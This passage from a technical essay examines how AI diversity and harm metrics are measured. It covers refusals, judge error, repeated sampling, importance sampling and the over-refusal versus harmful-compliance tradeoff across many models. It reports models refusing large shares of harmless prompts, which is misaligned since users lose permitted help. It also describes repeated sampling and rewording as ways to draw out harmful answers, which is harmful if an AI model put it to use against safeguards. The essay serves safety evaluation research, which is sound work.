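| Original | 84% | 3 | 37 | 99,699 | 0.03% |
| DAT | 50% | 112 | 11 | 268 | 99.66% |
| ASD | 31% | 1 | 169 | 99,981 | 0.01% |
| DAT, then ASD | 35% | 160 | 2 | 77 | 99.89% |

The DAT and ASD models gave a harmful answer to only 1% of these plain requests, but the DAT model produced 268 different answers and the ASD model produced 99,981. If a researcher measured diversity by counting different answers, the ASD model would seem more varied than the original, even though it had become much more likely to refuse harmless questions.

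The DAT model's answers would count as alike under any measure of distance. Two random answers from its pool match at least 99.3% of the time, so their average distance is below 0.01 if the maximum distance is 1. The ASD count is harder to interpret because changing a comma is enough to make an answer different, so almost 100,000 different texts could still express only a few ideas. The contrast was less extreme for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ASD gave 72,999 different answers, compared with 67,289 for the original model and 161 for DAT.

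To examine the cause, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how likely each Qwen model was to produce each refusal in a fixed set. DAT had taught its model one particular sentence. The average log-probability per token of that model's own stock refusal rose by 4.03, while those of the other refusals fell by 33 to 46. ASD had made its model more likely to refuse in general, with increases of 0.75 to 1.59 across all kinds of refusal. Preference data might have a similar effect to DAT if the preferred response to every risky request is the same sentence, but this experiment doesn't test that.

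None of these studies calculated a diversity score both with and without refusals, so they don't show how large the distortion is in practice. If refusals are spread evenly across prompts, the formula with the original illustrative distances gives a score of 0.21 at a 1% refusal rate and 0.26 at 5%, up from 0.20 with no refusals. The effect is probably small for news summaries and grade-school mathematics, which should rarely provoke a refusal. It could be much larger on prompts close to the boundary of what a model will answer. Jordan's six models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

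### Removing refusals changes the sample

One solution is to delete the refusals and calculate diversity among the remaining answers. This removes the mixed pairs, but each model's score may then cover a different set of prompts.

Suppose a test has 80 factual questions, on which a model's answers are 0.15 apart, and 20 requests for crime fiction, on which they are 0.40 apart. The model's diversity score is the average over all the prompts, 0.20. After tuning, the model refuses all the fiction requests and answers the factual questions exactly as before. With the refusals removed, its score falls by a quarter to 0.15, although diversity hasn't changed on any prompt the model still answers. If the model had instead refused the prompts with the least varied answers, the score would have risen.

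The comparison of Olmo 3's correct answers had the same weakness. Refusals also reduce the number of answers per prompt. This doesn't bias the mean pairwise distance if refusals are unrelated to what the model would otherwise have written, but it makes the estimate noisier. Twelve completions give 66 pairs, while two give only one. Distinct-k and the Vendi Score depend directly on the number of answers, so a model with 12 completions has less chance of a high score than one with 16.

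*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), shows how much refusal counts can differ between versions of a model. They used supervised fine-tuning to give five models a friendlier style and compared their accuracy with the originals'. On three of the four tasks, they removed refusals before calculating accuracy. The table shows some of the refusal counts, each out of an initial 14,000 answers. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, TriviaQA of general knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA of questions about common misconceptions.

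| Model | Task | Original | After warmth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | MedQA | 633 | 50 |
| Llama-8B | MedQA | 708 | 56 |
| Mistral-Small | TriviaQA | 14 | 147 |
| Mistral-Small | TruthfulQA | 94 | 261 |
| Qwen-32B | TriviaQA | 7 | 93 |
| Qwen-32B | TruthfulQA | 266 | 124 |

For Llama-70B on MedQA, the warm model's average includes 583 more answers than the original's. If the original tended to refuse the hardest questions, the warm model answered more of them, and its accuracy will look worse for that reason alone. The bias doesn't have a consistent direction, since after training Qwen-32B refused more often on general knowledge questions but less often on questions about misconceptions.

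The selection effect here is too small to overturn the result. If the warm Llama-70B had answered all 583 extra questions wrongly, its error rate would have risen by at most about four percentage points. The error rate on MedQA rose by an average of 8.6 points across the five models. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran paired tests, which compare the two versions on identical prompts. A diversity experiment could do the same by including only prompts that every version answered at least twice. But the result would then apply only to prompts that no version consistently refuses, which may be the least interesting for a study of safety training.

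Diversity could be more vulnerable than accuracy to this kind of selection. In the study of warmth training, refusals made up at most about 5% of the answers on each of the three filtered tasks. But adversarial training made the Qwen model in the previous section refuse roughly half or more of a set of safe prompts, and removing refusals at that rate could leave few prompts that two versions of a model both answered.

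Even small changes in how a user phrases a request can affect which answers remain after refusals are removed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models the same tasks with different cues about the user's identity. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in a dialect such as African American Vernacular English or Singlish. If researchers removed refusals before comparing answer diversity across users, they would be comparing answers to different sets of tasks.

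Another option is to measure effective diversity with a quality test that rejects refusals. Refusals then earn no credit, and every prompt stays in the average. But the score falls whether the model refuses more often or writes more bad stories, and it doesn't show which happened. Diversity among non-refused answers, reported with the refusal rate, at least separates these two causes.

### Finding the refusals

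Any method that removes refusals first has to identify them. The simplest way is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't" or "as an AI". Ibrahim and colleagues used a list of such phrases and counted 50 refusals on MedQA from the warm Llama-70B and 710 from a version trained to sound cold. But training a model to sound warmer can change the wording of its refusals as well as their number, so some of that gap could come from warm refusals that don't contain any of the phrases.

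Jordan compared phrase matching with two judge models from other companies and counted a response as a refusal only when both judges agreed. For GPT-5 mini, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave 20.9%. This model often opens with words of refusal and then answers the question. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because this model tends to refuse in conversational wording that the phrase list doesn't cover. GPT-5 mini refuses almost five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase matching, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

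Wrongly removing an answer leaves fewer answers to compare, and perhaps an unrepresentative selection of them, while missing a refusal leaves mixed pairs in the calculation. In the example with four refusals and 12 answers, removing all four refusals gives the correct score of 0.20. If the phrase list misses one refusal, the score is 0.29, which is almost 50% too high. If it misses two, the score is 0.36.

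Phrase lists are especially likely to miss soft refusals, which avoid the request without saying no. Li and colleagues call a refusal implicit if no phrase in it directly rejects the requested action. In one of their examples, a user asks for a toxic boast and the model gives advice about avoiding boasts. Implicit refusals made up 10% of all refusals but 31% of those from Qwen3-8B, or 34% when that model reasoned before answering. In the adversarial training experiment, nearly all of the DAT model's refusals of safe prompts were direct, while all but one of the ASD model's were indirect. A phrase list might remove most of the DAT refusals but leave many of the ASD ones, so the two models' remaining outputs would differ in diversity even if their non-refusal answers were equally varied.

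Judges also have to decide what counts as a refusal. When a user asked how to terminate a Python process, the ASD model called the request inappropriate and then gave the right commands. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count this as an indirect refusal. Jordan instructs the judges to look at the content the user receives and ignore any warnings around it, so the same answer would count as compliance. Part of the ASD model's low score on safe prompts therefore depends on how the researchers defined refusal.

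To check the judges, Jordan hand-labelled 100 responses, chosen mainly from cases where errors were likely. The judges agreed with each other on 89, and their shared verdict matched Jordan's label on 81 of those. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled as a refusal a response that Jordan had labelled as an answer. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary responses, but difficult cases may be concentrated in particular models. Among the prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol refused, the share that it also answered in another response ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan treated disagreements between the judges.

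### Refusals that don't come from the model

Some requests to commercial models get no response from the model because a separate classifier run by the provider blocks them before or during generation. Of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, the classifier for Opus 5 blocked 794, including 517 that the benchmarks' creators had labelled harmless. Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals a user would have encountered came from the classifier. GPT-5 mini had no blocks. The table shows how the two models' refusal rates depend on how refusals are counted.

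| What counts as a refusal | GPT-5 mini | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a stock phrase | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Judged refusals, as a share of all prompts | 20.9% | 10.3% |
| Judged refusals, as a share of prompts that the classifier let through | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| Judged refusals and blocks, as a share of all prompts | 20.9% | 20.7% |

Users see the two models decline almost equally often. A rate that excludes blocks by the provider's classifier better describes what training did to the model, because preference tuning doesn't change the classifier.

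How blocked responses affect a diversity score depends on how the researcher's software records them. If it saves each block as an empty answer, 16 blocks count as a batch of 16 identical answers, which has no diversity. If it skips them, the prompts drop out of the average, which creates the same selection problem as removing refusals, and researchers may not notice. Li and colleagues set aside 58 blocked responses from their 3,200. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each had 19 of 200 responses blocked, while several other models had none. Researchers who run open models on their own computers avoid this problem unless they add a classifier.

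## How is the risk of harmful output measured?

Researchers can turn a judge's labels into a measure of risk in several ways, and the resulting figures for one model can range from under 1% to over 70%.

### From one answer to many

Per-prompt risk, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. The harm rate is the average over a set of prompts, which researchers estimate as the share of sampled answers that a judge marks as harmful. At-least-once risk is the probability that at least one of n answers to a prompt is harmful. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and

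at-least-once risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each answer has a probability p of 0.001 of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 1% in ten answers and 63% in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the user sends the same prompt each time in a new conversation. If the user rewords the request after each refusal, p changes from one attempt to the next.

Research on jailbreaks usually reports an attack success rate. Some papers report the share of answers that are harmful, while others report the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of attempts. The same attack has a success rate of 1% with one attempt per request and about 60% with 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues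 that many claims about which system is safer rest on similarly mismatched comparisons.

None of these rates measures severity. Suppose one model writes a crude insult in one answer out of 100, and another gives workable instructions for a poison in one answer out of 10,000. The first has a harm rate 100 times as high, but most people would worry more about the second.

Judge scores can look like a measure of severity, but they usually measure how fully the model complied. The written rubric for StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and combines them as

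score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8,

with 0 for any refusal. A detailed insult can score 1, while a vague description of a deadly poison scores 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording severity separately from compliance.

### Equal averages, different risks

Two models with the same harm rate can pose quite different risks when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The table shows three invented models, each with a harm rate of 1% on 100 prompts. The last four columns give the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful answer.

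| Where the risk lies | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at 100%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten prompts at 10%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Every prompt at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A developer could fix the model in the top row by finding one bad prompt, but the model in the bottom row has no such prompt. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish the two models.

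The spread doesn't affect the chance of at least one harmful answer when a service answers each prompt once and the prompts are drawn at random from the same population. For n prompts, that chance is 1 − (1 − harm rate)^n for all three models. An operator who wants to know how many harmful answers to expect from ordinary traffic therefore needs only the harm rate. Predicting what happens when people resend the same request, or when the novelist draws 16 answers in search of a new plot, also requires knowing the spread.

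### When no harmful answer appears

A clean test doesn't show that the risk is zero. A prompt with risk p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Harmless answers in a row | Upper bound on per-prompt risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
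| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A prompt whose risk equals the bound has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in its next n answers. The novelist's one harmful answer in 16 is compatible with a per-prompt risk anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.

Diversity experiments often draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. If all 8,000 answers are harmless, the average risk across those prompts is at most about 0.04%, though any one prompt could still have a risk of 17%. For new prompts from the same source, the upper bound on the harm rate is higher, about 0.6%, because the 8,000 answers cover only 500 prompts. If some prompts always produced harmful answers and the rest never did, the 15 extra answers per prompt would add no information.

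### Ten thousand answers to each request

Finding rarer harm takes many more samples. The table extends the earlier Llama-3.1-8B figures from Angell and colleagues to all five models they tested. One of their 313 requests is for help with an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details, much like the one the novelist received.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
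|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo's 0.3% is one request, and its 17.9% is 56. Sampling also reversed the order of two models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model (presumably Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper's text gives a version number that doesn't match any of the five models) gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in the greedy test, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model has many slightly risky requests and the other has fewer but riskier ones. The order is otherwise the same in both columns, so the greedy test was a fair guide to which models were safer, though it measured how safe they were very poorly.

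A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent has a 63% chance of being included in the right-hand column. But a user who sends that request ten times has only a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer.

### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Direct sampling needs many samples to measure the risk of rare events. If the risk is one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples contains only one harmful answer on average. A request that yields exactly one harmful answer in 10,000 samples could have a true risk from about 0.0003% to 0.06%.

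Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They drew answers from a second model, the proposal model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrected for the difference. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested, q(y) its probability under the proposal model, and h(y) equal 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Then

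p = Σ π(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [π(y) / q(y)] × h(y).

The second sum is the first with each term multiplied and divided by q(y), so the two are equal. But the second is an average over answers from the proposal model, in which each harmful answer has weight π(y)/q(y).

Suppose the tested model has one possible harmful answer, which it gives with probability 0.0001, and the proposal model gives that answer 20% of the time. The answer's weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the proposal model, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. A sample of 500 answers from the tested model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

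The method is unbiased only if the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If it produces one too rarely, most runs will miss that answer and underestimate the risk, while an occasional run will include it with a huge weight and overestimate the risk. An ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would be enough. Nobody can build this model without already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely the tested model is to give them.

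The researchers matched their 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, and reduced the number of samples needed most where the fault was rarest. These reductions don't account for the work of choosing the proposal model, and the method requires access to the tested model's weights.

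The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harm, so it can't confirm the smallest risk estimates. Some of these, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far below what 10,000 samples could detect.

### Predicting the risk of new requests

A precise risk estimate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest rewording. In direct sampling, with 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest rewording of each. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue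 in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a safety test should vary the wording as well as draw several samples.

The estimates can still help to predict the worst case among requests that nobody has tested. Let F(t) be the share of tested requests with a per-prompt risk of t or less. If new requests come from the same population, each has a probability F(t) of staying at or below t, so

probability that at least one of n new requests has a risk above t = 1 − F(t)^n.

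For example, if 1% of tested requests have a risk above 10%, 100 new requests will include at least one such request 63% of the time. This calculation applies the at-least-once formula to requests instead of answers.

To test the prediction, the researchers split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to estimate F and the rest as the new requests. The predictions were close at several risk levels, but the test was easy because each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost always puts some versions of the same request on both sides. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new subjects. The method also can't predict a risk higher than any in the tested set, since F is already 1 there.

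### How much of the measured harm is judge error?

All of these estimates treat the judge's marks as correct. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its answers. If the errors are independent, the judge flags at least one of n answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers each. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge with an error rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

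Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation but report no human check of the answers their judge flagged. The judge is a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced this version and reported that it was among the automated judges closest to human ratings. However, that validation measured average error and correlation, which can look excellent whether the judge errs on one answer in 10,000 or one in 100. To confirm a rate below one in 10,000, people would have to label about 30,000 answers as harmless, and the judge would have to flag none of them.

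If the judge had the same error rate on every answer, the results for Olmo show that errors can't explain most of the 74.0% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so its error rate could be at most about two in 100,000 answers. Even if every flag on Olmo was false, about 68% of Llama's requests would still have drawn a truly harmful answer.

But judges don't make errors at the same rate on every model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers from four models, all of which the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%, even though they counted partial compliance and malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers,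 did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer.

The 22% can't be applied directly to the 10,000-sample experiment, because most of the labelled answers came from jailbreak attacks, which can produce garbled text, and the judge's cut-off was 0.5 instead of 0.75. The study does show that one flagged answer is weak evidence about a request, and its researchers advise collecting several per request. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful about 70% of the time. But a judge that misinterprets a request may make the same mistake on all five.

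*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) appears to contradict this. It compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers and found that StrongREJECT agreed well with the human labels. The results may differ because the studies had people label different kinds of answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), all eight judges rejected 918 of 1,040 answers and disagreed on only 112. A judge can score well overall by getting obvious refusals right and still do badly on the answers it flags. The coin-flip study included only flagged answers.

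The same eight judges' estimates of the share of harmful answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.6%. A rate can also be close to the human one because missed answers and false flags offset each other. OpenAI's moderation tool gave a rate of 5.6%, but it missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 45 others. Raising the cut-off on one judge's five-point scale from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3% for the same answers.

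Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on repeated sampling and judge error together. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three of their judging methods found no harm. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier, and 50% using a model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. An informal manual review put the share at about 42%. The choice of judging method could therefore double the measured risk under repeated sampling. The manual review was subjective, but it supports the main finding that repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that a single sample misses.

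Researchers can correct a harm rate if they know how often the judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true rate is θ, then

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

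The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the rate of harmful output measured by an LLM judge, using the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a set of answers that people have labelled, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same correction.

The correction works poorly when harm is rare. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 5% of answers. The corrected rate is 2.3% if its specificity is 97%, 1.2% if it is 96%, and zero if it is 95%. A labelled set of a few hundred answers is too small to distinguish reliably between these specificities. The formula applies to the rate for single answers, so researchers would have to correct p before calculating the at-least-once risk. For very rare harm, having people read the flagged answers is more practical,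 since there are few of them.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Because a model can lower its harm rate simply by refusing more, a harm rate needs an over-refusal rate beside it. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, published an audit in May 2026 that measured both:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | toxic prompt).

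The two rates have different denominators, so neither determines the other. The audit covered more than 7.1 million answers from 21 openly released models (its results table lists 22) on four benchmarks. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table here gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, which has 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 655 toxic prompts.

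| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B had almost the same rate of harmful compliance, but Llama refused about 14 times as many harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B would rank best of the five models if only over-refusal were measured. Airavata did badly on both measures, which shows that frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety.

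Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its harmful compliance. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on one model, Airavata. In the OR-Bench figures, the correlation is about −0.02 across all 22 models but about −0.38 without Airavata, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply less with toxic ones. With so few models, this could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the two rates can trade off but don't have to, and that researchers can't infer one from the other.

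Several of the audit's 0.00% results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The audit reports a rate of 0.00% for Falcon3-7B with a margin of error of zero, but it tested the model on 655 toxic prompts, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. It also reports 0.00% harmful compliance for every model on the BOLD benchmark, which contains no toxic prompts.

Over-refusal was much easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance. When a second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the same answers, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, the judges' over-refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 8.61% and 8.71%, and their harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

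One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the cases where the Llama and Qwen judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. A person can agree with at most one judge in each case, so the counts should add up to no more than 50. They might make sense if the reviewer used broader categories than the judges did, but as described they don't show which judge is better.

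The audit used only greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B had one of the best pairs of figures in the audit, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests when Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request.

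## Can diversity look healthy while harm goes unmeasured?

Yes, most diversity measures compare a model's answers with each other without checking whether any are harmful. Two models can therefore have the same diversity score even if one gives far more harmful answers. Effective diversity could be an exception if its quality test rejected harmful answers, but the tests described earlier checked only whether programs ran and whether stories were well written.

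### The same score for a safe model and a dangerous one

The same table of pairwise similarities can occur with any number of harmful answers, from none to all of them, so diversity scores computed from it don't measure harm. Suppose two models each write 16 letters from a con artist to his victims. One model's letters are comic and would fool nobody, while the other's are ready to send and convincing enough to defraud someone. If the letters differ from each other by the same amounts in both batches, the two models get the same mean pairwise distance and the same Vendi Score.

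Diversity and harm can still be correlated in practice, because training can change both at once. A base model's outputs are usually more varied than those of the assistant developers make from it, and the base model is usually more willing to help with a dangerous request. But the direction of the relationship depends on the training, so nobody can infer one from the other.

A small amount of harm also barely changes the score. Let h be the share of a model's answers that are harmful. If harmless answers are 0.20 apart on average, harmful answers are also 0.20 apart, and a harmful answer is 0.80 from a harmless one, the expected mean pairwise distance is

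D = (1 − h)² × 0.20 + h² × 0.20 + 2h(1 − h) × 0.80.

| Share of harmful answers | Diversity score | Chance that 16 answers include no harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.201 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.212 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.308 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.500 | under 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0% |

If one answer in 1,000 becomes harmful, the score rises by about 0.0012. This change is hard to detect even when scores are averaged over many prompts. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.0022, nearly twice the size of the change. Someone who read a few batches of 16 answers would probably find nothing wrong either, because 98% of such batches would contain no harmful answer.

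Larger amounts of harm can misleadingly raise the diversity score. When 10% of a model's answers are harmful, it looks 50% more diverse than a harmless model, because a harmful answer counts as variety just like a refusal or an original story. A model that always gives harmful answers gets the same score as one that never does. Some harmful answers would not even count as variety, because their embeddings are almost the same as those of correct answers. An example is a medical answer that recommends 5,000 milligrams of a drug instead of 500.

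The choice of prompts makes the problem worse, because researchers usually measure diversity on requests for stories, summaries or solutions to mathematics problems. A model that would explain how to make a poison is unlikely to do so when asked to summarize the news. On such prompts, h can be zero for both safe and dangerous models, in which case no amount of sampling would distinguish them.

### Five versions of LLaMA-7B

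In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured diversity and harm on the same models. They tuned an SFT version of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

To measure diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each harmless prompt. To measure harm, they sent the models 1,000 harmful requests from DataAdvisor and 700 from BeaverTails, then used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to classify each answer as harmful or not. The table shows results at temperature 1, with diversity measured on Sequential Instructions, a set of 533 harmless prompts.

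| Training | Combined diversity | Embedding distance | EAD | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.498 | 0.211 | 0.786 | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 0.498 | 0.209 | 0.788 | 2.0% | 17.9% |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.188 | 0.791 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| KTO | 0.496 | 0.202 | 0.790 | 34.3% | 28.6% |
| ORPO | 0.509 | 0.212 | 0.806 | 45.8% | 41.6% |

The SFT and PPO models had the same combined diversity score to three decimal places, but the SFT model gave harmful answers to 913 of the 1,000 DataAdvisor requests and the PPO model to 20.

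The SFT model learned only from ordinary instructions, while the training data for the other four models included safety preferences, so much of this gap may come from the data rather than from preference tuning itself. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their design isolates the effect of adding safety data, but the design also changes the training method.

The confound doesn't affect comparisons between the four preference-tuned models, because they started from the same SFT model and learned from the same mixture of data. Their diversity scores ranged only from 0.490 to 0.509, but their share of harmful answers on DataAdvisor ranged from 2.0% for PPO to 45.8% for ORPO. ORPO scored slightly higher than PPO on diversity, so someone choosing between them on diversity alone would have picked the far more harmful model.

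The paper describes the combined score as the average of embedding distance, a measure based on natural language inference, and EAD, but the published scores equal the average of embedding distance and EAD alone. Including the inference measure would leave all five models between 0.56 and 0.58, so it would not change the conclusion. But averaging embedding distance, which measures meaning, with EAD, which measures wording, can hide a loss of either kind of diversity. On AlpacaEval, another set of harmless instructions, embedding distance was 0.288 for the SFT model and 0.195 for the KTO model, a drop of about a third. EAD rose from 0.764 to 0.805, so the average of the two fell only from 0.526 to 0.500.

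Refusals are unlikely to have distorted the diversity scores much, because the five models wrongly refused at most about 1% of the Sequential Instructions prompts by the main judge's count. A different judge might have produced a different count. On a sample of answers from similar models, GPT-4o's labels matched the main judge's for at least 98% of wrongful refusals, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini's labels matched for only about half.

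The judge matched human labels for harm 98.4% of the time. That check used answers from four other models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself, so it shows less about how well the judge handled the tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. But modest judge errors can't explain a gap as large as 2% to 91%.

The methods may rank differently on other models. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, KTO did best on DataAdvisor, with 15.8% harmful answers, compared with 42.1% for DPO. The tuning method, like the diversity score, is therefore not a reliable guide to harm.

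### Changing diversity without retraining

The same study also varied the temperature, which changes a model's diversity but not its training. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 more than doubled the combined diversity score of every model on Sequential Instructions. Most harm rates on DataAdvisor barely moved or fell slightly:

| Training | Diversity at 0.1 | Diversity at 1.0 | Harmful at 0.1 | Harmful at 1.0 |
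|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.204 | 0.498 | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 0.206 | 0.498 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 0.231 | 0.490 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 0.228 | 0.496 | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 0.218 | 0.509 | 50.1% | 45.8% |

PPO is the exception, because its harmful answers rose from 4 to 20 in 1,000, which is more than chance would usually produce. Its rate on BeaverTails hardly changed, though (18.0% and 17.9%). More diversity can therefore leave the harm rate almost unchanged, even when the increase comes from a setting that affects every answer. These rates are per answer, so they don't measure how often repeated attempts at one request would eventually succeed.

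More variety improved safety when a reward model chose among the answers. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the SFT model and kept the one their reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. On DataAdvisor, 88.1% of the chosen answers were harmful at temperature 0.1, compared with 73.9% at temperature 1. The SFT model itself was about equally harmful at both temperatures, so the more varied candidates probably gave the reward model more chances to find a harmless one.

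The improvement was still modest. If the SFT model had an 8.7% chance of giving a harmless answer to each request, 77% of batches would have contained at least one. Either the reward model often failed to select the harmless answer, or the harmless answers came mostly from a few requests.

### Less variety and more harm

If tuning reduces diversity by making a model more cautious, a less diverse model might be expected to be safer. An experiment by Samuel and colleagues shows that the opposite can happen. They further tuned the finished assistant versions of three models, using prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, and compared four ways of building diversity into preference tuning or leaving it out:

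- Ordinary DPO, in which the preferred answer is the one that a reward model scores higher for following instructions.
- DivPO, which sorts answers into a high-reward and a low-reward group, then prefers an unusual answer from the high group to a typical one from the low group. Samuel and colleagues treated an answer as unusual if the model gave its tokens low probabilities.
- DDPO, which gives a training pair more weight if its preferred answer is more unlike the alternatives. Its developers designed it for creative writing, with stories written by people.
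- ReDiPO, the researchers' own method, which takes extra ideas from the base model.

They used *NoveltyBench* to count the distinct answers in batches of ten. They measured harm as the share of plainly worded harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench that drew a harmful answer. The last two rows show the comparison with DDPO mentioned earlier, which used story prompts from DDPO's training data.

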